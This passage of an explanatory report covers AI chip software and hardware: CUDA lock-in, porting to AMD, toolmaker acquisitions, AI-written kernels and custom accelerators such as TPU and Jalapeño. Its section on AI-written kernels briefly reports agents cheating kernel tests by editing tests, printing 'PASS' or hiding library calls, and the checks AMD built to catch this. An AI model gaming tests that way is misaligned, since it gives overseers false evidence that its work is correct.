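A good program avoids this by copying a block of each matrix, called a tile, into a small, fast memory beside the arithmetic circuits and using each number many times. Tiles of 256 by 256 reduce the traffic by a factor of 256, to about a billion bytes. Reading that much data still takes twice as long as the arithmetic. The chip can save more time by keeping numbers that neighbouring tiles both need in a shared cache.

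Multiplying matrices on a chip takes several pieces of software. PyTorch checks the sizes of the matrices, the number format and which chip holds the data. It then selects a kernel, a small program that thousands of threads on the chip run at once. It can take a finished kernel from the chipmaker's library, which is cuBLAS for Nvidia and hipBLASLt for AMD, or have a compiler write a new one. The new kernel combines the multiplication with the next few steps, so the chip does not have to write intermediate results to memory and read them back. Another compiler translates the kernel into the chip's own instructions. Finally, the runtime reserves memory and puts the kernel in the chip's queue. Maincode, a company that wrote its own software for AMD's chips, compares the runtime to a small operating system.

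The right tile size depends on the chip. With tiles of 256 by 256, the result has 256 tiles. The B200 has 148 processing units, so it computes 148 tiles in the first round and 108 in the second, leaving 40 units idle. AMD's MI350X has 256 units and could compute all the tiles in one round. Tiles of 128 by 128 would keep nearly every unit of the B200 busy for seven shorter rounds but double the memory traffic. Real kernels involve many more such choices, and a kernel that suits one chip can run correctly but slowly on another.

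Engineers used to find good settings by trying thousands of them. *Architecting for Hardware Diversity* (Zhang, Rahman and colleagues, 2026) describes a program called Origami that instead uses the chip's cache sizes and memory speeds to calculate how long each tile size should take. It chooses in microseconds, and on AMD's chips, code using its choices reached 93% of the speed of code tuned by exhaustive testing.

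### How CUDA became the standard

GPUs began as graphics chips. In the early 2000s, scientists who wanted to use them for other calculations had to represent their data as images. In November 2006, Nvidia announced CUDA, which let programmers write GPU code in the common language C with a few additions.

Nvidia gave CUDA away and made nearly all its GPUs able to run it, including the cards it sold to gamers, so a student could learn to program a GPU on a home computer. In 2012 three researchers at the University of Toronto used two gaming cards to train AlexNet, a neural network that won an image-recognition contest by a wide margin. One of them, Alex Krizhevsky, had written its kernels in CUDA. In 2014 Nvidia released cuDNN, a free library of kernels for neural networks, and the makers of the main frameworks built on it.

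CUDA runs only on Nvidia's chips. Since 2021 its licence has also forbidden users to decompile the programs it produces in order to run them on other companies' chips. Competitors backed OpenCL, an open standard for chips from many makers, but Nvidia could more reliably expect to recover the cost of improving CUDA than any competitor could with OpenCL.

Giving CUDA away made sense for Nvidia because a chip and its software are complements, like Cournot's copper and zinc. If a separate company had owned CUDA and charged for it, its markup would have reduced GPU sales. Nvidia owned both, so it could charge nothing for the software and recover the cost from the chips.

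### What keeps users on Nvidia's chips

Nvidia publishes hundreds of libraries, for tasks from linear algebra to weather simulation, and a company that switches to another supplier's chips needs a replacement for each one it uses. AMD has counterparts to the most important ones, but they have often been slower. When Meta began preparing to train on AMD's chips, AMD's library for moving data between chips took twice as long as Nvidia's. After much joint work, Zhang and colleagues reduced the gap to 10–15%.

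Programmers also have habits and skills that suit Nvidia's hardware. Nvidia's GPUs run threads in groups of 32, while AMD's MI350X runs them in groups of 64, so code written for groups of 32 can leave half the threads idle on AMD's chip. AMD has adopted groups of 32 in its newest accelerator, the MI455X. This should help programmers who know CUDA, but AMD has to rewrite many of its own kernels as a result.

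Widely used software also has fewer undiscovered bugs. Shan and colleagues describe an AMD kernel that caused a model with few users to give fluent but wrong answers and score zero on a test of school mathematics. AMD fixed the fault in June 2026, but a month later the model's score still fell from about 94% to 80% at one level of use. Such faults are hard to notice because nothing crashes. AMD also has less than a tenth of Nvidia's capacity for testing its own software.

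Even the dimensions of models reflect Nvidia's hardware. In 2023 the researcher Andrej Karpathy made a small language model train about 25% faster by increasing its vocabulary from 50,257 tokens to 50,304. The 47 extra entries had no meaning, but 50,304 is a multiple of 64, so the GPU could divide the vocabulary matrix into full tiles. Developers now choose such dimensions from the start. These dimensions also suit other chips, but training settings chosen to fit one chip's memory may not. Meta made one model train 26% faster on AMD's chips by changing the training settings to use the chips' larger memory.

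These obstacles matter least to the largest buyers. Suppose moving to another chip costs $20 million in engineering and makes computing 10% cheaper. A company that spends $1 billion on computing would save $100 million, while one that spends $10 million would save only $1 million and should keep its current chips.

### Nvidia's margin and how much of it comes from software

In the three months to 25 October 2026, Nvidia had data-centre revenue of $107.6 billion, more than twice as much as a year earlier. Its gross margin was 74.8%, so it sold its products for about four times what they cost to make. The salaries of the engineers who write CUDA are counted separately, in operating expenses, which came to $9.2 billion, or 8% of total revenue. secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026) notes that Nvidia expects a gross margin of 71% to 72% in the following quarter.

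Analysts often attribute much of this margin to software. Liang (2026), in *How AMD and Anthropic plan to build an AI factory*, writes that Nvidia's power has never rested on the performance of its GPUs alone. These are judgements, because CUDA has no separate price from which to measure its contribution.

As a rough comparison, AMD's gross margin was about 50% in 2025, though this included processors for PCs and servers. If AMD earned the same on accelerators, Nvidia's advantage would be 25 percentage points, a third of its margin. Part of that advantage would come from Nvidia's faster networking, its larger orders from TSMC and its ability to deliver when chips are scarce, so software would explain less than a third of the margin. Software also increases the number of chips Nvidia sells.

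Nvidia's gross margin rose by 1.4 percentage points in the year to October 2026, even though leaving CUDA had become easier. For now, the shortage of computing capacity probably does more to keep Nvidia's prices high than the difficulty of leaving CUDA. Large buyers order chips well in advance, however, so easier switching may still put pressure on prices later.

### Software that works with several companies' chips

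Google released the framework TensorFlow in 2015, and Facebook, now Meta, released PyTorch about a year later. Both were free. Researchers came to prefer PyTorch, in part because it let them run and inspect a model line by line. These frameworks hid CUDA from most users, so in principle they could change the chip without changing the model. But nearly everyone developed and tested on Nvidia's GPUs, so the frameworks worked best on those chips.

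Other free tools cover the steps between the framework and the chip. Google's XLA compiles whole models for TPUs and other accelerators. Triton, a language that Philippe Tillet began at Harvard and OpenAI released in 2021, lets programmers describe a kernel tile by tile and leaves the arrangement of threads to a compiler. It was initially designed for Nvidia's GPUs, and AMD and others later added support for theirs. The serving system vLLM, which researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, released in 2023, stores each request's intermediate results in small blocks instead of reserving one large space. It could serve two to four times as many requests as earlier systems without making users wait longer.

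Neutral software saves a lot of repeated work. Connecting five chipmakers directly to 200 model developers would take 1,000 adaptations, while connecting all of them to one shared layer would take 205.

However, a toolmaker can collect very little of this value. Suppose a new tool makes a rival's chips easy to use and Nvidia responds by cutting its prices 5%. Buyers would save more than $5 billion on one quarter's data-centre sales, and those that stayed with Nvidia would save money without installing the tool.

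A toolmaker also has to compete with free products. Nvidia pays for CUDA out of chip sales, and Google, Meta and OpenAI needed their tools for their own work. Customers also worry that if they build a product on one supplier's compiler, they would struggle to refuse a price increase. Many therefore insist on open-source code, which they could maintain themselves. Toolmakers often charge instead for support or for running models on rented chips, a business in which they compete with cloud companies.

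Modular, which two former Google employees founded in 2022, tried to build an independent business in this layer. Evertiq's *Qualcomm acquires AI software company Modular* (2026) describes its product as a platform that lets developers run AI on different chips without rewriting their code. In June 2026 Qualcomm agreed to buy the company for $3.9 billion (Le Monde Informatique, *Qualcomm s'empare de Modular pour 3,9 Md$*). Hsiao's *Qualcomm completes Modular acquisition to expand AI software platform* (2026) reports that the purchase closed in July. Chip companies have bought several other toolmakers.

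| Toolmaker | Main product | Buyer | Year of agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nod.ai | Compilers for several kinds of chip | AMD | 2023 |
| OctoAI | Compiler and serving software | Nvidia | 2024 |
| Brium | Compilers and tools for running models | AMD | 2025 |
| CentML | Software that makes models run faster | Nvidia | 2025 |
| Modular | Programming language and serving software for several kinds of chip | Qualcomm | 2026 |
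| Hugging Face | Website and free libraries for sharing and using models | Nvidia | 2026 |

A chipmaker can pay for software that nobody else will pay for, because the software can help it sell chips. At a gross margin of 50%, Qualcomm would recover the price of Modular by selling another $7.8 billion of chips. Qualcomm sells few data-centre accelerators, so it benefits if customers can easily switch chips. It therefore has good reason to keep Modular's software working on many different chips.

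Nvidia's incentives are the opposite. It agreed to pay $12.93 billion for Hugging Face, whose site more than 18 million people use. In *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face* (2026), Nvidia's co-founder Jensen Huang promised that the site would continue to support other companies' accelerators and would not require customers to use Nvidia's. This public promise is useful, but it leaves many decisions open, such as whose bugs the engineers fix first. In Grossman and Hart's terms, Nvidia would buy the right to make those decisions.

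Nvidia's recent treatment of AMD has been mixed. In 2025 Nvidia said it would not help AMD adapt to changes in Nvidia's library for communication between chips, but in June 2026 it accepted AMD's code into NIXL, a library that moves data between machines serving a model. Shan and colleagues, who had encouraged AMD to submit the code, report that AMD had previously spent engineering time maintaining its own copy of NIXL.

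### Moving from CUDA to other chips

AMD's software was poor until recently. The research firm SemiAnalysis described its failings in December 2024, and Patel, Chen and Nishball (2025) reported rapid progress four months later. SemiAnalysis, which once gave AMD no chance of catching up with Nvidia, now thinks it has a great chance if it can solve its manufacturing problems and give its programmers enough chips to test on.

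Zhang and colleagues, engineers at Meta and AMD, made the most detailed public comparison. They moved the training of Meta's recommendation models, which choose posts and advertisements, from Nvidia's B200 to AMD's MI350X. A program translated the CUDA code into AMD's equivalent, and AI agents repaired the parts that did not compile. The translated code ran, but further work made some models up to 1.5 times faster, so testing only the translation would have underestimated the AMD chip's speed by as much as a third.

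After this work, the engineers trained ten models on equal numbers of each chip. On average, AMD's chips processed 101% as many examples per second as Nvidia's, with individual models ranging from 82% to 130%. AMD's chips were weakest at matrix multiplication, which took 1.3 to 1.7 times as long as on Nvidia's, but they did better on other kernels.

The average depends on details of the test. Meta ran AMD's chip at 1,000 watts but limited the B200 to 750, below its standard 1,000, so that it could be cooled with air. The test also used recommendation models, and AMD's chip was slower at an operation that takes up more of the computing time in language models. Meta has trained language models on more than 2,000 of AMD's chips but has not published a comparable test for them. Still, the result shows that a company with Meta's engineers can move important work away from CUDA, and Meta now trains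 on tens of thousands of AMD's chips.

TPUs and Trainium differ enough from GPUs that translating CUDA line by line would achieve little. In 2023 Fraser Mince, Sara Hooker and colleagues tested how well the main frameworks worked on different hardware. A framework could lose more than 40% of its key functions when moved to another type of chip, and most PyTorch functions that did work on a TPU ran more than ten times slower than on a GPU. Amazon has since released TorchNeuron, which lets programmers use PyTorch more directly on Trainium. According to Frontier's *AWS TorchNeuron Opens PyTorch to Trainium. NVIDIA's Hardest Lock-In Survives* (2026), TorchNeuron was still a test version in October 2026 and could not run kernels written specifically for CUDA. Companies that design their own accelerators avoid part of this problem by writing their models for those chips from the start.

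Nvidia's software lead has also shifted to the harder task of running a model across many machines and chips. Large services now often split a request between two groups of machines, one processing the prompt and the other generating the answer. They may also spread the parts of one model over dozens of chips. Open software for doing both on Nvidia's GPUs appeared in early 2024, while AMD published its first instructions in January 2026. AMD has since shown that many of the individual techniques work, but combinations of them still fail on some models.

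### Kernels written by AI

In early 2025, AI models were poor at writing kernels. Stanford researchers tested them on KernelBench, a set of 250 tasks, and even the best matched PyTorch's speed on fewer than one in five. That February the Japanese company Sakana AI announced kernels up to 100 times faster than PyTorch's, then acknowledged that its system had found ways to cheat the test.

The models improved quickly. In July 2026 Tom Brown, a co-founder of Anthropic, said that one engineer had left Claude to adapt the company's software to AMD's MI355X chip over a weekend. By Monday a leading Anthropic model was running on the chip and had got faster throughout the weekend, according to a Chinese news report (李, *一周末打通AMD全套适配*). In November Anthropic said that its model Claude Mythos Preview had done such work in about three days, when it used to take up to 12 months (Downing, *Anthropic says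 Claude Mythos Preview cut AMD MI355X onboarding*, 2026).

The three-day figure covers only reading prompts with one model, not a complete service. Anthropic also sells the model that did the work, and AMD has agreed to invest up to $5 billion in Anthropic (James, 2026, *AMD to supply Anthropic with 2 gigawatts of Instinct MI450 GPUs*). The size of Anthropic's order for AMD chips is better evidence, because Anthropic would lose a lot of money if it could not program them.

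One of Meta's kernels took twice as long on AMD's chip as on Nvidia's because many threads were adding numbers to the same place in memory and had to wait for each other. An AI agent identified the problem from measurements and rewrote the kernel so that each group of threads first added up its own numbers. The time fell from 32 milliseconds to 14, which was 15% to 20% faster than on Nvidia's chip, and the whole model trained 25% faster. Agents improved more than 80% of the dozens of kernels that Meta gave them, in about a tenth of the usual time.

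AMD has its own agent for this. According to AMD's *GEAK V3*, it can improve kernels that span several files. Much of the effort has gone into stopping such agents from cheating. AMD's tools now discard an agent's changes to the tests, search for code that just prints "PASS", and reject kernels that contain hidden calls to a finished library. Shan and colleagues conclude that it is now easier to generate a kernel than to establish that it is correct and fast.

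One person converted a CUDA program for AMD's chips in 30 minutes with Claude Code. Wccftech pointed out that simple programs are easy to convert because AMD's software imitates CUDA, and doubted that the converted program would use the chip's caches well. Meta's results suggest that doubt is too pessimistic for a company that can measure its kernels carefully.

Agents have made it much cheaper to replace libraries and have reduced the need for specialist programmers. They help less with testing, because every agent needs chips to run its code on and AMD has far fewer to spare than Nvidia. Nvidia can also use agents. When the Chinese company MiniMax released its M3 model in 2026, AMD's chips served it faster at first, but AMD acknowledges that Nvidia quickly caught up.

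### The hardware lottery

In her essay *The Hardware Lottery* (2020), Sara Hooker, then a researcher at Google, argued that a research idea can succeed because it suits the available hardware and software, even if other ideas are better. Her main example was neural networks. Researchers knew how to train them by the 1980s, but ordinary processors were too slow to show what large networks could do. In 2012 a team at Google used 16,000 processor cores to train a network that learned to recognise cats. A year later, another team trained a network of similar size on three machines with GPUs, chips whose development the gaming industry had paid for.

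Hooker worried that specialised chips would make it more expensive to try unusual ideas. In 2019 two other Google researchers, Paul Barham and Michael Isard, had given the example of capsule networks, a proposed alternative to ordinary image-recognition networks. Even small experiments with them were slow because existing libraries did not handle their operations efficiently. The 2023 tests of frameworks, which Hooker helped run, also support her argument, since a researcher who chooses an uncommon chip may lose many of the usual tools.

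More recent evidence is less clear. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, released V4-Flash in April 2026. The model uses three types of attention (the operation that relates tokens to each other) and connects its layers in an unusual way. AMD found that each of these choices conflicted with an assumption in Megatron-LM, Nvidia's widely used training software. This confirms that existing tools work better with familiar designs. But DeepSeek still trained the model, and AMD got the training to work on its own chips.

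Researchers can also write software to suit an idea. Mamba, a 2023 design that processes text without attention, does an important part of its computation outside matrix multiplication. Its creators, Albert Gu and Tri Dao, wrote a special GPU kernel to make it run fast. AI agents should make such kernels easier to write, which weakens the software part of Hooker's argument. But agents cannot change the circuits of a finished chip, and all the leading accelerators devote most of their computing power to matrix multiplication. The success of the same kinds of models on GPUs, TPUs and Trainium is therefore weak evidence that those models are the best possible.

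The argument is hard to test further because researchers rarely publish ideas they abandoned for running too slowly. The expert systems of the 1980s had computers designed for them and still disappointed their buyers, so suitable hardware does not guarantee success.

### Why Nvidia releases its own models

Nvidia trains a family of models called Nemotron and lets anyone download them, along with much of the training data and instructions. As with CUDA, which it also gives away, the aim is to sell more chips. A company that runs an open-weight model has to buy or rent accelerators, and most of those are Nvidia's. At its present margin, Nvidia would recover $1 billion spent on a model from about $1.3 billion of additional sales, or 0.3% of its data-centre revenue at the October rate.

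Open-weight models also make Nvidia less dependent on the few large customers that have their own chips. A hospital or car manufacturer that adapts an open-weight model is unlikely to design an accelerator. Sales to the largest cloud and internet companies were $60.1 billion in the quarter to October 2026, about 70% more than a year earlier, while sales to all other data-centre customers almost tripled to $47.5 billion. The second figure overstates demand from ordinary businesses because it includes sales to companies that rent chips to the big model developers.

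Huang argues that open weights let businesses, universities and public institutions use advanced AI without training every model from scratch. This is true, and it also helps Nvidia's sales. If several developers give away good models, competition lowers the price of models and leaves customers with more to spend on computing. Nemotron does not have to be the best of these models, because Nvidia also benefits when a customer chooses another company's open-weight model.

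Training models also helps Nvidia design and demonstrate its chips. Nvidia trained its larger Nemotron 3 models with NVFP4, a format it introduced for its own GPUs. NVFP4 stores each number in four bits and gives every group of 16 a shared scale. Other developers have adopted the format, so AMD added circuits for it to the MI455X. Nemotron 3 also combines attention with Mamba layers, which gives Nvidia practical experience with a less common design before it decides what its next chip should do well.

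Nvidia's Nemotron models create some risk for the company, because OpenAI and Anthropic, which buy its chips, also sell models. TSMC won its customers' trust by never competing with them. Nvidia does compete with some of its customers, but it gives Nemotron away and earns its money from chips, so it has less reason than a rival model developer would to withhold chips from OpenAI or Anthropic.

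## Companies that design chips for their own models, 2015 to 2026

Google was already developing models when it began designing chips, years before Nvidia, which started with chips, added models. In 2013 Google's engineers calculated that if people used voice search for three minutes a day, recognising their speech with neural networks would double the computing load on the company's data centres. Ordinary processors would have cost too much, so Google designed a chip that did little except run neural networks. This chip, the first TPU, was working in Google's data centres by 2015, 15 months after the project began.

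### Google's TPU

The first TPU could only do inference, which means running a model that has already been trained. It did most of its computation in a 256-by-256 grid of small multipliers. The chip first loaded one of the model's parameters into each multiplier. Input numbers then entered at the left and moved one place to the right with each clock tick. Each multiplier multiplied the passing input by its stored parameter, added the result to a running total from the multiplier above, and sent the new total down. Finished sums came out at the bottom.

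Engineers call this a systolic array because the data moves in regular pulses, like blood pumped by the heart. The design saves energy because the chip reads each input from memory once and uses it 256 times. The grid had 65,536 multipliers and ran at 700 million cycles a second, so the chip could do about 92 trillion multiplications and additions a second. The multipliers handled 8-bit whole numbers, which need much smaller circuits than the 32-bit numbers that researchers then used for training.

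*In-Datacenter Performance Analysis of a Tensor Processing Unit*, published in 2017 by Norman Jouppi and his colleagues at Google, compared the company's TPU with an Intel server processor and Nvidia's K80 GPU, both of which Google was using at the same time. The tests used six programs that represented 95% of Google's inference work. On average the TPU was 15 to 30 times as fast as the other two chips and did 30 to 80 times as many operations per watt.

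Across individual programs, the TPU ranged from 1.2 to 71 times as fast as the Intel processor. The slow programs spent most of their time waiting for memory, which supplied 34 billion bytes a second, less than 0.5% of the rate of Nvidia's B200 today. The engineers estimated that the TPU would have been roughly three times as fast with the K80's memory.

The K80 was also a poor comparison, since Nvidia had not designed it for inference with 8-bit numbers. Nvidia replied that its 2016 chip, the P40, was twice as fast as the TPU. But the P40 was rated at 250 watts and the TPU at 75, so even by Nvidia's figures the TPU did about 1.7 times as much work per watt. Google's advantage over the best chip it could buy was therefore much smaller than the published averages suggest.

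Later TPUs could also train models. Training makes many tiny corrections to the parameters, and 8-bit whole numbers are too coarse for that. Google therefore introduced bfloat16, a 16-bit format that covers as wide a range of values as a 32-bit floating-point number but with less precision. Training also requires many chips to exchange results quickly, and much of Google's later work went into connecting them.

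| TPU | Year | Main additions | Most chips in one linked group |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 2015 | Inference only | Not linked |
| v2 | 2017 | Training, faster memory, direct links between chips | 256 |
| v3 | 2018 | Liquid cooling, more arithmetic | 1,024 |
| v4 | 2020 | Optical switches that can rearrange the links | 4,096 |
| v5p | 2023 | More and faster memory | 8,960 |
| Ironwood | 2025 | 8-bit arithmetic suited to large language models | 9,216 |

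In 2026 Google divided the eighth generation into two chips, the 8t for training and the 8i for inference.

Google has worked with Broadcom since 2016 to turn these designs into finished chips, according to Huxiu's *阿莫迪，你比张无忌还厉害* (2026), a Chinese article on AI companies' chip plans. Google decides how the chip should work, and Broadcom converts that plan into a physical layout that a factory can print. Broadcom also has its own tested circuits for moving data on and off a chip. TSMC then manufactures the chip.

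A company can therefore start designing chips without mastering every part of the work, but it must pay Broadcom's markup, which is high, though lower than Nvidia's. Stigler's reasoning about specialists explains why Google pays it. Broadcom does the same work for several customers, including OpenAI, so it can keep more specialist engineers busy than any one of those customers could.

### Amazon, Microsoft and Meta

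Amazon bought the Israeli chip designer Annapurna Labs in 2015. It announced Inferentia, a chip for running models, in 2018, and Trainium, a chip for training them, in 2020. Trainium3 followed in December 2025. Fortune's *Anthropic plows toward an IPO* (2025) reported Amazon's claim that it had more than four times the computing power and nearly four times the memory bandwidth of its predecessor. These figures compare complete systems, with 144 chips in the new one and 64 in the old, so each chip is about twice as fast.

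Amazon's programme is large mainly because of Anthropic. Huxiu reports that one group of data centres, Project Rainier, contains almost 500,000 Trainium2 chips, and that Claude was running on more than a million of these chips by the end of 2025. Engineers from the two companies talk almost every day about everything from individual kernels to the basic design of the next Trainium. Amazon owns the designs and makes the final decisions, but co-design under a contract lets Anthropic influence the chips without owning them.

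Microsoft announced its first accelerator, Maia 100, in 2023. In January 2026 it introduced Maia 200, an inference chip, and claimed 30% better performance per dollar than the newest hardware it was already using. According to Parekh, the programme has had delays and Microsoft has shortened its list of future chips. Unlike Amazon, Microsoft had no outside model developer using its chips in very large numbers, although Huxiu reports that Anthropic has discussed using Maia.

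Meta designed its Meta Training and Inference Accelerator (MTIA) chips first for its recommendation models. Reuters reported in 2025 that Meta had abandoned an early inference chip after a disappointing small-scale trial and had spent billions of dollars on Nvidia's GPUs in 2022 instead. In August 2026, Meta planned to start producing a new chip called Iris that September, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic confirmed it is designing custom chips for Claude*.

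Shan, Xie and Nanos (2026) write in *OpenAI Jalapeño* that Microsoft's and Meta's chip programmes have not got off the ground despite years of effort. This understates Meta's progress, since its chips run its recommendation models. Both companies had plenty of money and a great need for accelerators, so their difficulties suggest that these are not enough to make a chip programme succeed.

### How many chips justify a design

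Designing an advanced AI chip costs roughly half a billion dollars, according to industry sources cited in ARY News' *Anthropic weighs building its own AI chips, sources say*. Suppose a company can buy a merchant chip, one sold to any customer, for $40,000. Its own custom chip would cost $15,000 to manufacture but do only 60% as much work. Replacing one merchant chip would take 1/0.6, or about 1.67, custom chips, which cost $25,000, so the company would save $15,000. At that rate, it would recover the $500 million design cost after replacing about 33,000 merchant chips with about 56,000 custom ones.

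The result depends heavily on how good the custom chip is.

| Work done, compared with the merchant chip | Cost of replacing one merchant chip | Saving | Merchant chips replaced at break-even |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | $15,000 | $25,000 | 20,000 |
| 80% | $18,750 | $21,250 | 23,500 |
| 60% | $25,000 | $15,000 | 33,000 |
| 50% | $30,000 | $10,000 | 50,000 |
| 40% | $37,500 | $2,500 | 200,000 |
| 30% | $50,000 | −$10,000 | Never |

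If a custom chip does 30% of a merchant chip's work, the company loses $10,000 for every merchant chip it replaces, so making more custom chips increases the loss. At 37.5%, the company saves nothing by replacing a merchant chip, because the custom chip also costs 37.5% as much.

A custom chip can fall below that line by arriving late. If the merchant chip doubles in speed at the same price during the design period, a custom chip that would have done 60% of the merchant chip's work now does 30% and is worth less than nothing. 赵 puts the usual time from design to large-scale use at 18 to 24 months (*OpenAI和Anthropic都要“自研芯片”，除了成本，还有其他原因？*), and Nvidia now releases a faster generation about once a year.

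Failed designs also raise the break-even point. Meta, for example, abandoned its early inference chip. If a company expects to abandon half its designs, each successful one has to recover $1 billion, and the break-even point rises from 33,000 to 67,000.

The calculation also leaves out the bargaining power that a custom design can give a buyer, even if the chip does not work very well. Nvidia's price includes a large margin, and a buyer with a credible alternative can ask for a discount. If a company buys 100,000 merchant chips and its design project persuades the seller to take $5,000 off each, the discount covers the cost of the project before any custom chip is installed. But because each merchant chip now costs $35,000, the saving from using a custom chip instead falls to $10,000, and break-even rises to 50,000 chips. A custom design can therefore be a good investment because of the discount,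 even if the chip itself is disappointing. Outsiders cannot tell whether this happened from the number of custom chips a company installed alone.

When a company cannot get more power for its data centres, it cares more about how much work a chip does per watt than about what the chip costs. A custom chip that does 60% of the work of a purchased chip on half the power does 20% more work with the same electricity.

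### Fitting the model to the chip

A company that controls both the model and the chip can design each to suit the other. This co-design can raise the share of the company's computing that runs on its custom chip. One example is the size of the matrix unit, the chip's grid of multipliers. Google used grids of 128 by 128 in the TPUs it introduced from 2017 to 2023 and returned to 256 by 256 in 2024. A larger grid does more arithmetic for each number it reads, but it is harder to keep all its multipliers in use.

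A model's attention runs in parallel parts called heads. Each head represents a token by a short list of numbers, often 128, and compares two tokens by multiplying their lists together. A list of 128 fills one side of a 128-by-128 grid of multipliers. On a 256-by-256 grid, it fills only half of one side, and half the multipliers are unused. The developer could fill the larger grid by using half as many heads with lists twice as long. For example, 32 heads with lists of 256 need as much arithmetic as 64 heads with lists of 128. But the developer has to choose before training, because the model's parameters depend on the choice, and has to check that using fewer heads does not make the model worse.

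The same applies to experts. Many large models divide their layers into these small networks and run only a few of them for each token. An expert 640 numbers wide fits exactly into five blocks of 128. With blocks of 256, it needs three and leaves the last half empty, so a sixth of the grid's work is wasted.

Some AI developers appear to design their models for particular chips. In Sequoia's interview *Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis*, Patel, who founded the research firm, says DeepSeek designed the experts in its V3 model for Nvidia's Hopper chips and those in V4 for Nvidia's Blackwell chips and Huawei's accelerators. He says Google's TPUs run DeepSeek's models poorly but Google's own models very well. Google tailors each version of Gemini to a particular TPU generation, and the model performs much worse on older ones. Patel also thinks OpenAI's models use a smaller share of their parameters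 for each token than Anthropic's do, so TPUs suit Anthropic well but OpenAI poorly.

Nvidia has an advantage that has little to do with CUDA, because developers tailored most of the best open-weight models to GPUs. A company that downloads one of these models has a reason to rent GPUs even if AI agents could write all the software for another chip.

Patel argues that twofold improvements in each of the model, the software and the chip can produce a 100-fold gain, instead of an eightfold one, when engineers design all three together. He gives no separate measurement of the effect of co-design, and Anthropic's choice of chips suggests that the effect is much smaller. Claude runs on chips from Google, Amazon, Nvidia and AMD. If fitting a model to one company's chip made it ten times cheaper to run, Anthropic could hardly afford to use chips from the other three.

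Co-design is also risky because the chip's designers have to guess what models will look like when it arrives and for several years afterwards. About 90% of the inference work for which Google designed the first TPU came from two older kinds of neural network. In 2017 Google's researchers introduced the transformer, the design behind today's language models. Their colleagues reported in 2021 that one transformer, BERT, made up 28% of Google's inference work about two years after it was published. Google's chips remained useful because transformers also consist mostly of matrix multiplication. A chip with circuits for a more specific feature of the older networks would have been less useful.

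### OpenAI's Jalapeño

OpenAI announced its first chip in June 2026 in *OpenAI and Broadcom unveil LLM-optimized inference chip*. OpenAI designed the architecture, Broadcom turned it into a manufacturable chip and supplied the networking, and the electronics company Celestica worked on the boards and racks. TSMC makes the main part of the chip. OpenAI says it took nine months to go from initial design to tape-out, when designers send the finished plans to the factory. Shan and colleagues count about 16 months because they start from when the team was hired in mid-2024. Both times are fast, and OpenAI credits its own models with part of the speed.

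Jalapeño only does inference. Processing a prompt takes a lot of arithmetic, while the speed of producing the answer depends mainly on how fast the chip can read its memory. Many large services give these two tasks to separate groups of machines. OpenAI decided against this because the balance between prompts and answers changes during the day, so chips in one group would sit idle while requests waited for the other.

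It tried instead to make one chip good at both. Each part of the chip has its own nearby portion of the memory, so data travels a shorter distance. The memory can supply 15.4 trillion bytes a second, almost twice as much as Nvidia's B200. A fast network links 128 chips in a rack and up to 2,048 across 16 racks, so a very large model can stay within one connected system. The matrix units also handle small blocks, so the chip's performance depends less on a model's dimensions than a TPU's does.

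In August 2026, OpenAI published speed tests of its Jalapeño chip on three open-weight models in *Jalapeño’s first results show industry-leading speed and efficiency in AI inference* (2026). According to the hardware site ServeTheHome, OpenAI compared the chip with the best results that other accelerators had achieved by July. The table shows Jalapeño's peak output as a multiple of Nvidia's. Output per chip is calculated from OpenAI's figures and the chips' rated power, which is 700 watts for Jalapeño, 1,200 for Nvidia's GB200 and 1,400 for its GB300.

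| Model | Nvidia system | Output per kilowatt | Output per chip | Shortest time for a whole answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 120B | GB200 | 1.9 | 1.11 | 1.03 seconds against 1.80 |
| DeepSeek R1 | GB300 | 1.7 | 0.83 | 1.65 seconds against 5.99 |
| Kimi K2.5 | GB300 | 1.5 | 0.77 | 1.56 seconds against 5.31 |

On the two larger models, one Jalapeño does less work than one Nvidia chip at peak output, but it uses half the power. That matters a great deal to OpenAI, which, according to Shan and colleagues, is currently short of electricity for its data centres rather than money or space. Jalapeño should also be cheaper to make, because it has one main piece of silicon while each of these Nvidia chips has two.

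OpenAI also reports that its system did more than 50 times as much total work as Nvidia's, and in one case 104 times as much, when both served each user at the fastest speed Nvidia's system could reach. Nvidia's system can reach that speed only by serving very few people at once, which wastes most of its capacity. The figures are correct for customers who need extremely fast answers, but few services run their machines that way.

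Shan and colleagues watched the tests in OpenAI's laboratory and confirmed that answers to mathematics questions produced on the chip were as accurate as those produced on Nvidia's chips. They did not run the full set of tests themselves, and they point out several limits. In each test, the model read about 8,000 tokens and wrote 1,000, with no further conversation. AI agents work through long sessions in which the system has to store and find earlier results, which is harder to do efficiently. The three models were also not the newest, and newer models are usually harder to adapt to a new chip.

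Nvidia's next generation, Rubin, is a fairer comparison because it uses the same type of memory as Jalapeño and was already reaching customers in August. In Nvidia's July results, Rubin produced 5.4 times as much output per megawatt as the GB200. Jalapeño produced even more per megawatt, but the two were about equal in output per dollar. The Rubin results used speculative decoding, in which a small model guesses several tokens ahead and the large model checks them together, while Jalapeño's did not. This technique typically cuts the cost of a token to between a third and a fifth, so Jalapeño may have more room to improve, though the software for both chips was still immature.

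Sarah Friar, OpenAI's chief financial officer, argues in *The full stack behind abundant intelligence* that hardware designed for the company's own work makes its models faster, and that better products then bring in more users from whom it can learn. But two of the three models used to test Jalapeño came from Chinese developers and were not in the original plan for the chip. Within two months, OpenAI had all three running well with the help of its AI coding agent, Codex. If Jalapeño is good at running almost any large language model, much of its advantage comes from specialising in inference, which an independent chip company could also do. OpenAI reports that the advantage is larger on its own newest models, but it has not published the figures.

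OpenAI plans to begin using Jalapeño by the end of 2026. Axios' *OpenAI says its Jalapeño chip offers spicy performance* (2026) describes the first installation as a limited number of systems, with more capacity in 2027. Broadcom's chief executive has described a small prototype deployment in 2026 and growth from 2027 to 2029. Shan and colleagues expect most of the 2027 production to come at the end of that year. By then, Jalapeño will be competing with newer chips than the ones in the August tests.

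OpenAI's next target is 100 megawatts. A rack of 128 chips and the rack of ordinary processors that controls it need about 160 kilowatts, so 100 megawatts would supply roughly 80,000 chips. That is more than the 56,000 custom chips needed to break even in the earlier example, but 100 megawatts is only a tenth of the gigawatt scale that OpenAI and Broadcom have announced. OpenAI is well into developing a second generation and has begun to plan a third. It still needs other companies' chips for all its training and most of its inference.

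### Anthropic's chip team

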